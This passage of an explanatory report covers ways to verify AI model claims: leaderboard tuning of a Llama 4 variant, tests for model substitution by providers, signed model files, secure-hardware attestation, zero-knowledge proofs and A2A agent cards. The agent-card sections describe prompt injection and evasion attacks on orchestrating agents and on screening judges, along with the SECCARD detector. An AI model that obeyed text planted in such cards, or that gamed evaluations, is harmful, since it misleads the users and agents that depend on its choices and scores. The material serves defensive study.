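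LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to voters, and LMArena changed its own policies. It also added the released version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

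Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena (*Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, thevergetoday.pages.dev). Mark Zuckerberg said more bluntly, on a podcast quoted by Willison (2025), that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning.

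Meta's leaderboard entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the announcement included the word "experimental", so the name was not quite false. But the score belonged to a different version from the one Meta released, and a developer choosing a model would naturally take it to describe the released weights. LMArena could check whether it did only after it had the released version to compare.

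### Providers that recognise or dilute a test

A dishonest provider could watch for test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Unfinished Wikipedia passages are fairly easy to spot, and Parikh's questions are public. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to avoid this problem, which uses ordinary users' questions and needs only one answer to each from the service. The tester generates many answers to the same question with the reference weights, then ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable its words are to the reference model. If the service runs the right model, its answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so a cluster at one end suggests a different model.

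The provider can also use a different model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model into those of the original and ran Gao's test on the mixture. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate for an honest provider.

### Harmless differences that trigger alarms

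Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips and programs add them up in different orders. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, for example, tiny differences in one model's calculations on two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100.

A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models. Even with randomness switched off, the services never returned exactly the same text as the copies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

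Hidden instructions are a bigger problem for these tests. Many providers add a line such as "You are a helpful assistant" before the customer's text. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried three such additions on five small models without changing the weights. Gao's test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and Zhu's did so in eight. For three of the models, adding a single space was enough to cause a false alarm in Gao's test. Wang and colleagues instead compare which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as three calendar programs. Their test gave one false alarm in 15.

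Changes in reasoning settings can also cause false alarms. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time, but it flagged the same model 61% of the time when only its reasoning effort had changed.

A tester can set the alarm threshold high enough to allow for every setting an honest provider might use, but the test then misses small substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that after such an adjustment, versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests had no power to detect a provider that substituted 10% of its answers, given 200 requests. The company's own method first estimates how random the service's answers are overall, which accounts for much of the effect of honest settings, and then counts the individual answers that still look very unlikely for the advertised model. In 13 of 16 combinations of models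 and settings, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared honest. But it detected no substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform and the answers were long.

Testing would be easier if the provider cooperated. If the provider and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's "random" choices, the tester can predict nearly every token. *DiFR* (2025) used this method to detect heavy compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

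### Closed models

Most of these tests require the tester to run the model's weights, which isn't possible for a model like GPT-5 because OpenAI does not publish them. To check a reseller, a tester can instead use the developer's official API as the reference. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter, and all nine matched the official API.

Customers can't test the official API by comparing it with itself. If OpenAI gave every customer a compressed GPT-5, the reference would be compressed too. Repeated tests can show that a closed model has changed, but not whether the service ran the advertised model on the first day. Chauvin and colleagues saw no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to customers could reliably catch a determined provider, and suggested that providers run models on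 secure hardware that can attest to what it is running.

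## Model claims backed by secure hardware or cryptographic proof

Suppose a buyer doubts Fenwick's claim that its translation model scores 87% on a test. If the weights and the test are both public, the buyer can repeat the test. But Fenwick may keep the weights secret to protect its business, and the test's owner may keep the questions secret so that nobody trains on them. Fenwick can still support its claim by signing the model's files, running the test on secure hardware that reports what happened, or publishing a mathematical proof of the result. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before but is more expensive. The methods are easier to compare if the claim is worded exactly, as in "The model with hash H scores 87% on test set T."

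### Signing the model's files

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, launched a specification for signing models. OpenSSF (2025) credits contributors at Google, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies.

A model usually comes as a folder of files. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the signing software hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. Fenwick's might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

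```
README.md      9c41...e07a
config.json    07be...5a11
weights.bin    5fd2...13c8
```

H is in the last line. Fenwick signs the manifest, and anyone who downloads the folder can recompute the hashes and check the signature. The signature ties the weights to the model card in README.md because it covers both, but Fenwick could still sign new weights with an old card.

A developer can sign a model with an ordinary private key, but the key can be stolen. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends short-lived certificates instead. The training software logs in under its own identity or a developer's, gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and stores the certificate and signature in a public log. Fenwick can watch the log for models signed in its name, including any that an employee released secretly.

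OpenSSF points out that the team that deploys a model is usually not the team that trained it. Maruseac, a Google engineer who leads the signing project, therefore wants software to check a model's signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, chooses it for an application or builds another model from it. The project plans to add signatures for datasets.

As with any signed declaration, the signature shows the buyer only that someone with access to Fenwick's signing identity approved these exact files, not that the 87% figure is true.

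### How secure hardware reports on a program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed-off area inside a computer, often called an enclave. The processor isolates the program in the enclave from everything else on the machine and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens there. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed report that a given program ran on given inputs. For Fenwick's claim, the process would go as follows:

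1. Fenwick loads a test program into the enclave. The chip hashes the program and the software it starts with. The result is the program's "measurement".
2. The program reads the weights and the test set, and hashes both.
3. The program runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The program passes H, the hash of T and the score to the chip. The chip adds the measurement and signs everything with a private key that never leaves the hardware.
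5. The buyer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, which shows that the report came from a genuine chip.
6. The buyer compares the measurement with the hash of a test program that the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, has read.

The other steps are useless without the last one, because a genuine chip will sign a report for any program, including one that ignores the model and prints "87%".

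### Laminator and verifiable model cards

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen et al., 2024) uses attestation to build model cards whose entries come with evidence. A short Python script runs in an Intel enclave, measures one property and outputs metadata in Hugging Face's format. The buyer's software has a list of approved scripts and the fields each may fill in, so a script approved for describing datasets can't supply an accuracy score. The software checks the metadata from each script and merges it all into one card.

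The team tested the system on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Their models had between 12,000 and 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They measured how much time the hashing and signing added to each task:

| What the enclave attested | Added time |
|---|---|
| The make-up of a dataset, such as its balance of men and women | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| That certain data and settings produced a certain model | At most 0.32% |
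| A model's accuracy on a test set | At most 0.35% |
| That a model gave a certain output for a certain input | 39% to 3,955% |

The chip takes about 30 milliseconds to sign a report, whatever the task. That is nothing next to a training run, but the smallest model needed less than one millisecond for an answer. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the enclave create an ordinary signing key, attest to it once and then sign each answer in software. By their timings, this would reduce the added time to between 17% and 117%. (The paper gives 0.17% to 1.17%, apparently because the researchers forgot to multiply by 100.)

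The percentages also exclude the overhead of using an enclave, because the baseline was the same work in the same kind of enclave. Training the larger film-review model, which has 2 million parameters, took 59 hours in an enclave, and Laminator added about an eighth of a second to that.

### Attestable Audits and secret tests

If an outside auditor gives Fenwick the test, Fenwick could train on it, and if Fenwick gives the auditor the weights, they could leak. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send their files to an enclave instead.

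The enclave starts from a published program, creates a pair of encryption keys and attests to the public key. Fenwick and the auditor each check that attestation, then encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them. The auditor's code runs the test in a sandbox, whose extra isolation protects the enclave against malicious code from either party. The enclave publishes a single score and an attestation in a public log. The attestation links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

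Customers can then use the model through an enclave that runs only weights whose hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and its audit score.

The team tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts each from tests of general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic requests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). At the measured speeds, the job would take 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.

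Most of the extra cost came from having no GPU. The enclave itself slowed the work by only about 10%, although it needed a machine that cost twice as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with its own secure mode, such as Nvidia's H100, could reduce the overhead to about five times. When they wrote, that mode did not work across several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

The enclave's limited memory also required compressing the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An enclave can attest that one model is a compressed copy of another, but a customer using the full model would still be relying on a score measured on different weights.

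The scoring rule mattered almost as much as the compression. Excluding answers that the program could not interpret raises the 51.4% to 57.4%. Because the attestation includes a hash of the test code, an auditor can't switch rules unnoticed after seeing the result.

### Trust in the chip and its maker

Anyone who relies on an attestation must trust the chip's maker, because whoever controls the maker's root key can certify false reports. In the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon both supplies the secure hardware and owns the data centre. This kind of attestation also does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips, as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes.

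Researchers have published several ways to break secure hardware. Some attacks run as software on the same machine and infer secrets from side effects of the computation, while others involve tampering with the machine. Physical attacks are a particular worry because the company whose claim is in doubt may own the machine and have unlimited time alone with it. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked attestation key would undermine Laminator. A forger with that key could sign reports for tests that never took place.

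Chip makers repair some flaws with new firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The attestation identifies the firmware version, so a buyer can reject reports from versions with known flaws. This doesn't help someone who accepted a forged report before the flaw became public.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers. If a buyer insisted on matching reports from all of them, a forger would have to break every maker's hardware. But the repetition would also make theft easier, because each machine would hold the weights and the test, and breaking any one machine would expose them.

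### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets Fenwick convince a buyer that a calculation with secret numbers gave a certain result, without revealing the numbers. Fenwick first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that, like a hash, binds Fenwick to them without disclosing them. Its software then expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations. The proof shows that Fenwick has numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the commitment.

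Checking the equations one at a time would take the buyer as long as running the model and would expose the weights, so the buyer uses a shortcut based on a property of polynomials. Suppose Fenwick claims that two lists are identical when one is (3, 1, 4) and the other is (3, 1, 5). Used as coefficients, they give the polynomials 3 + x + 4x² and 3 + x + 5x². These are equal only when x is 0, so almost any value of x exposes the difference. At x = 10, they come to 413 and 513.

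The same test works for long lists. Two different lists of a million numbers give polynomials that agree at fewer than a million values of x. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws x from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, so the chance of picking one where the lists agree is about 1 in 2 × 10³¹. Proof systems turn the model's equations into a series of checks like this one, and a zero-knowledge system also masks the numbers it reveals. The software calculates x by hashing what Fenwick has already committed to, so Fenwick can't choose a value where the lists agree, and anyone can check the proof later.

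*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full demonstration of cryptographic proofs for a model's test results. The developer proves that the model produced each answer on a public test, and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights. Anyone can then check the proofs and add up the score. A developer who fears that a rival will train a copycat model on the answers can hide them and prove only the final score, but this takes more computation.

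With this method, generating a proof for a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking the proof took under three seconds.

### Larger models and faster proofs

Proofs have since reached models more than a million times larger. *ZKTorch* (2025) broadened the range of models, reporting proofs on one server for every model in a standard industry suite for small devices. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for an earlier system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. Solberg's Sable appeared in November 2026, as did FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

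| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 1 | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One full run | 6.5 minutes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 | 2.2 minutes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 1.5 minutes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds |

The times come from different machines, and the systems prove different things. The *zkLLMPoT* figure leaves out the commitment to the weights, which would take about half an hour for the largest model. The FlashProve figure is an average over batches of 24. Its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

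Sable proves the computation of a whole reply, including the random choice of each word. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. The proofs therefore suit models whose weights are already public. A customer of Larkhost, the invented hosting company, could use one to check which open model had answered. The check would take 19 seconds on one processor core, with no GPU, though the proof is a 135-megabyte file.

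FlashProve hides the model's weights. Its default proof covers only the model's most likely next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice test where the answer is one letter. An optional mode checks every token of a longer reply, but less strictly. At the speed Solberg reports, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one H100. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a production system takes to read the same text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range.

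Both systems also convert the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, because their proofs need every step to be exact and the floating-point arithmetic of ordinary services rounds slightly differently on different machines. On Wikipedia text, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original at 7% to 9% of positions. The effect on test scores can be smaller. Two Qwen3 models lost at most 1.6 points on a general knowledge test. Still, a proved score of 87% would apply to the whole-number version, and it would describe what customers get only if Fenwick served them that version.

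Song's own system tries to avoid the substitute model by checking random samples of the original floating-point calculation, with an allowance for rounding. At its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as swapping the whole model, would affect far more than half of it. That is probably true of a provider who doesn't know the threshold, but the threshold is public, so a provider could keep its cheating below it.

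### The same claim under each method

Fenwick's claim looks like this under the three methods:

| Question | Signature | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did H score 87% on T? | Not shown | Shown, if the chip is sound | Shown, usually for a whole-number version |
| Is H the model in use? | Shown only to someone who has the files | Shown for each attested answer | Shown for each proved answer |
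| Did the model train on T? | Not shown | Partly, if training also ran in an enclave | Not shown by a proof of the score |
| Does T measure what matters? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The stronger methods still need the signature, because neither shows who made the model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a setting in which the buyer's software accepts a proof if any weights that match the commitment produce the output. Larkhost could commit to its own weights and truthfully prove that they produced an answer. The buyer needs Fenwick's signature on the commitment to know that the weights are Fenwick's.

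Training on T is harder to rule out. If Fenwick trained the model in an enclave like Laminator's, the attestation would contain a hash of the training data, and an auditor with access to that data could search it for the test questions. But Fenwick built its model on babel-base, and the attestation would not cover how babel-base itself was trained. A secret test is a better safeguard, and if the auditor wrote T after Fenwick committed to H, the model can't have trained on it.

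Secrecy makes the last question harder, though. Suppose the publishing firm wants to translate novels and T consists of news articles. The firm can see the mismatch if T is public, but has to rely on the auditor's description if T is secret. South and colleagues concede that a verified evaluation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

Selective reporting also remains possible, since Fenwick could have tested 20 versions of the model and published the attestation for the luckiest.

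### What a program cannot measure

Laminator can attest to any property that someone can express in Python. Like the parts lists that training software can write, it can't establish facts such as whether the developer had permission to use the data. For these, Duddu and colleagues let an outside body, such as a research institute, sign an ordinary certificate. The institute might vouch for a dataset's origin, and the enclave could then show that Fenwick trained on that dataset. The buyer still has to trust the institute's judgement.

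A program can also run exactly as attested and still contain a mistake. Duddu and colleagues give the example of training methods that protect personal data. An attestation shows that the developer used such a method, but not that the code implements it correctly.

A claim about translation quality can be only partly proved. A common score, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that proves a BLEU score without revealing the translations. The proof shows that the score was calculated correctly, but a good translation may score badly because its wording differs from the human one. If the proof covers only the scoring, it also doesn't show whether Fenwick's model wrote the translations.

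### Who uses these methods

Signing is the easiest to adopt, since it needs no special hardware and doesn't slow the model. The tools are still young. In October 2025, the page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labelled the software "alpha", although the project had already announced a stable release. Companies use secure hardware for AI, but often to protect users' data rather than to support claims about test scores. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices on attested servers and lets outsiders inspect the software.

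Proofs are mostly at the prototype stage. Sharif (2026) states in an Internet-Draft that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version and its training data. Constantin (2026) calls FlashProve "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Anthropic suggests such proofs could eventually help verify that companies are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced in August $20 million in funding for this kind of proof. Its system was then limited to 16,000 tokens, and the company described its speed measurements as alpha results.

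Customers may not need a proof of every answer. South and colleagues propose that a provider reply at once and prove an answer later if the customer challenges it. Suppose Larkhost secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of its replies, a case that black-box tests often miss. If the customer challenges 30 replies at random, the chance that all 30 came from the right model is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the customer would catch Larkhost about 96% of the time. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents, the 30 proofs would cost $1.92. Larkhost would have to serve the whole-number version of the model and keep a record of each reply, and the contract would have to specify what happens if Larkhost can't produce a proof.

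## Agent cards: how software agents choose one another

In the examples so far, the publishing firm picked its own translation service. It could instead leave the choice to an agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps. If the firm wants a French novel in English, its agent might look for another company's agent to translate it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents a shared way to find each other, hand over work and return results. Google released it in April 2025 and in June transferred it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The first stable version came out in March 2026.

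An operator who wants other agents to send work to their agent publishes an agent card, a JSON file that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. Almost everything in the card is a factual declaration by the operator, who wants the agent to be chosen.

### What a card contains

The card goes at a fixed address on the operator's domain, such as fenwick.example/.well-known/agent-card.json. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, notes that the file was called agent.json until July 2025, so software built from an older guide may look in the wrong place. Suppose Fenwick Labs now offers its translation model as an agent. Its card could read:

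```json
{
  "name": "Fenwick Translator",
  "description": "Translates books and news from French.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://fenwick.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "fiction-fr-en",
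    "name": "Literary translation",
    "description": "Translates French novels into English.",
    "tags": ["translation", "fiction"]
  }]
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires eight fields in an agent card. The interfaces are the addresses that accept tasks, listed in order of preference with the message format for each. "Capabilities" covers optional protocol features, such as sending results piece by piece. The input and output modes are file types, and "skills" lists what the agent can do.

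Six more fields are optional: the provider, a link to documentation, an icon, the login methods, the login requirements and any signatures. So a valid card doesn't have to name the company behind the agent. None of the 14 fields gives the date of issue.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for programmers, describes skills as behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at". The card has no standard field for a success rate or a test result, so Fenwick's claim about novels would be hard to disprove. If the agent translates six novels out of ten acceptably, Fenwick could argue that the card is accurate.

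The specification's sample card mistakenly puts the login requirements in a field called "security", which the list of fields calls "securityRequirements". Since the specification advises software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise, anyone who copied the sample could publish login requirements that clients ignore.

### How an agent chooses

The firm's agent, called the orchestrating agent because it hands out parts of the job, starts with the addresses of possible providers. The addresses may come from the user, a catalogue or a settings file. The agent fetches each provider's card, and ordinary code checks whether the two agents share a message format.

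Ordinary code can't easily choose between the candidates, because A2A has no standard vocabulary for skills. One operator may write "literary translation" where another writes "fiction localisation". The orchestrating agent therefore copies each card's free text (mainly the name, description and skills) into its context, the text its language model works from, which also includes the user's request. The model compares the candidates and picks one, and the software sends the novel to the address on that agent's card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted the protocol since August 2026, agents do all this "without a human brokering the handoff".

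An agent card is machine-readable in a looser sense than a licence label. Software can match the label against a fixed list, but a language model has to interpret the card's prose, which the operator wrote to attract work. Ghumare likens the card's example requests to "product copy". Language models also don't reliably separate information from instructions, so a sentence in a card might steer the model as if the user had written it.

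### How many cards are on the public web

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) requested the agent card address on each of 36.1 million domains from Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl. They found 310 different valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

Their search probably missed many cards. It covered registered domains, so it would not have found a card at an address such as agents.fenwick.example. It also required all eight fields of the March 2026 version, so it would have missed cards in the previous format, which had a single address instead of a list of interfaces. In *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, the API directory APIs.io reports 421 providers with cards, of which 258 conform to the specification.

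Even so, these numbers are small for a protocol with more than 150 supporting organisations (Linux Foundation, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Organisations can support a standard without using it, and Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported in November that only five of 22 AI firms used A2A. Companies can also use it privately. The data company Eon, for example, uses it to connect parts of its own assistant (Agentic AI Foundation, *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*). A company has much less reason to doubt agent cards when all the agents are its own.

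### What the public cards contained

Two people independently labelled each of the 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious, and agreed on 300 (96.8%). Because both labelled about 91% of the cards benign, they would have agreed on 83.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (96.8 − 83.5) ÷ (100 − 83.5), or about 0.80, which is still good. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussing them, the pair settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

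The malicious card, from emc2ai.io, advertised a cryptocurrency-analysis agent called Einstein. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included an instruction to readers that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" when they recommend such tools. The card also included an unsupported claim of 94.7% accuracy.

A person would probably take that sentence for a pushy advertisement. It is more of a problem in an agent card, because a language model choosing a tool may read it and could follow it. The paper doesn't show that the sentence ever changed an agent's choice, and "malicious" may be a harsh word for it.

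The labels describe only the text of the cards. Neither labeller hired any of the agents, so Einstein might do excellent work. Any of the 282 benign cards could belong to an operator that steals whatever it receives, since a careful thief would write a modest, accurate-looking card.

### Three families of manipulation

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort possible attacks on cards into ten types in three families. An attacker could carry them out by registering a domain and publishing a card there, or by breaking into a reputable company's site and altering its card. The second is worse because other agents already trust the company.

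Attacks in the first family are meant to influence which agent is chosen. A card can include instructions to the orchestrating agent's model, or boasts and invented statistics that raise the agent's ranking. It can also include a request for approval, addressed to the security software that screens cards.

Cards in the second family misdescribe what the agent does. The simplest type lists skills that the agent lacks or that hide a different purpose. Another lists skills that look harmless one at a time but are dangerous together, such as reading a customer's files and sending messages to outsiders. A third adds skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose, such as the ability to move money on a weather assistant's card.

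Attacks in the third family help a bad card get past inspection. An attacker can swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, bury the harmful part in irrelevant text, leave fields incomplete or contradictory, or disguise the address where tasks will go.

The same weakness exists in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools such as databases and calendars. An MCP server supplies a written description of each tool, and the application's language model uses these descriptions to choose a tool. The main difference is that an MCP tool performs a specific operation for the agent, whereas an A2A agent takes over a whole task and keeps its methods hidden. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge that eight of their ten attack types apply to MCP directly and the other two apply with some changes. The damage could be greater with MCP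 because some tools run on the user's own computer and a server can change its list of tools during a session.

### Screening cards before an agent reads them

The same team built SECCARD, a program that checks a card before the orchestrating agent uses it. It works in layers:

1. A schema check confirms that the file has the eight required fields.
2. A set of fixed rules converts lookalike letters to ordinary ones, then searches for warning signs such as commands, superlatives, hidden characters, very long descriptions and suspicious addresses. It also measures how many distinctive words the skills share with the agent's description. Each sign adds points. A total below 3 is benign, 3 to 7 is suspicious, and 8 or more is malicious.
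3. A separate language model, the judge, reads the text and gives its own verdict.

The rules take little compute, and instructions in a card can't manipulate them, but they don't interpret what the card's text means. They rated the Einstein card only suspicious, while the judges detected an attempt to steer the choice of agent and rated it malicious. Instructions in a card can manipulate a judge, so SECCARD gives it no tools or memory and marks the card's text as untrusted. An attacker who manipulates the judge can cause a wrong verdict but gets no access to the orchestrating agent.

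The judge processes only the first six kilobytes of the selected text, which covered over 95% of the real cards in full. An operator should probably reject longer cards, because the orchestrating agent might otherwise process a passage that the judge did not.

SECCARD has no fixed rule for combining the layers' verdicts. The results below are for the judge alone. The team tried nine language models as the judge.

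### What an operator would face

For the 310 real cards, the team counted the suspicious and malicious ones together as "untrusted", which makes 28 untrusted cards and 282 benign ones. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the untrusted cards and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 100% but wrongly flagged 45.7%. For an operator who screens all 310 cards, those percentages mean:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
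|---|---|---|
| Untrusted cards caught | 25 | 28 |
| Untrusted cards missed | 3 | 0 |
| Benign cards flagged | 14 | 129 |
| Total flagged | 39 | 157 |
| Share of flagged cards that were untrusted | 64% | 18% |

If a person spent five minutes on each flagged card, reviewing GPT-5.5's flags would take just over three hours and reviewing Haiku's about 13. The extra ten hours would catch three more cards. An operator could save that time by rejecting every flagged card automatically, but with Haiku this would turn away nearly half of the honest agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only 25 cards, two of them wrongly, but missed five.

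These shares depend on how common untrusted cards are. In this sample, 9% were untrusted. If only 1% were, GPT-5.5 would flag about 58 of every 1,000 cards, and only nine of those would be untrusted. The sample also has just one malicious card, which is too few to tell how well any judge catches serious attacks.

The team therefore made its own attacks. For one test, it took 60 of the benign cards and produced ten altered versions of each, one for every type of attack. For another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 hostile cards from scratch, some blatant and some subtle. A judge had to label a malicious card malicious to get credit, while either warning would do for a suspicious one. The results for five of the nine judges were:

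| Judge | Attacks caught in altered cards | Original cards wrongly flagged | Attacks caught in synthetic cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1 of 60 | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 4 of 60 | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 9 of 60 | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0 of 60 | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 3 of 60 | 25.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a low rate of false alarms but missed about three attacks in ten. Detection was particularly uneven for boasting, which people also find hard to distinguish from an attack. GPT-5.5 caught all 60 altered cards that used exaggerated claims to gain a higher ranking, while Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, caught 17%.

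The third column doesn't fit the earlier results. The 60 original cards were a random sample of the 282 benign ones, so Haiku, which flagged 45.7% of the full set, should have flagged about 27 of them, but it flagged only nine. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap, and several other judges show a similar one. The paper doesn't discuss this. Until someone explains the gap, the rates from the full set seem safer for an operator to rely on.

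The tests also didn't involve attackers who adapt. Anyone can buy access to GPT-5.5 and rewrite a card until it passes, so 97% is probably an upper limit against a patient attacker. The team didn't measure how often bad cards fool a working orchestrating agent, but it cites an experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which altered cards sent orchestrating agents to an attacker's address.

### What a signature on a card adds

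An operator may sign its card, and the specification recommends that clients check at least one signature before trusting a card. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that signing and checking are separate options, so an operator can sign a card that no client checks.

If a card is unsigned, someone could alter it on its way to the client, sending the firm's novel to a different address or removing a login requirement. Fetching the card over an encrypted connection from Fenwick's own domain already provides much of the protection a signature would, so a signature is most useful when the card comes from somewhere else, such as a catalogue or a stored copy.

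A signature helps only if the client has the right key. The signature may come with a web address for fetching the public key, but the card's author chooses that address. An impostor could copy Fenwick's card, change where tasks are sent, sign the new version and supply their own key, and the check would succeed. The client needs to get the key from a list it already trusts, or at least confirm that the key's address belongs to Fenwick. The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare, writing on the foundation's own site, warns that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't establish identity. Even with the right key, the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation that holds it.

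Signatures also don't ensure that cards are current. Since a card has no date, someone could present an old signed card as new for as long as the key remains valid. Clients can also end up with outdated cards because of an operator's honest mistake. They store cards and later ask the server whether anything has changed, and the specification lets the server answer by comparing version numbers. If Fenwick removed a skill but forgot to raise the number, the server would report no change and clients would keep the old card.

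As with any signed declaration, the signature on an agent card doesn't show that the claims are true. Even a fresh card signed with the right key may overstate the agent's skills.

### Flaws that remain when everyone follows the rules

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looks for attacks that A2A allows even if everyone follows the specification and turns on every optional safeguard, including signatures. The researchers used language models to convert the specification into 929 short statements, then into a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in and 76 steps between them. The models searched the map for harmful sequences of permitted steps. The search produced 15 distinct findings that passed an automatic check, and the researchers confirmed 11 of them by hand.

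Two of the 11 concern agent cards. One is uncertainty about which signing keys to trust, and the other is that the protocol doesn't verify that an agent has the skills its card lists. A dishonest operator could advertise expertise in medical records, receive a hospital's files, keep a copy and return an invented analysis. The protocol would report no error, and if another agent used the analysis as input, the false information would spread.

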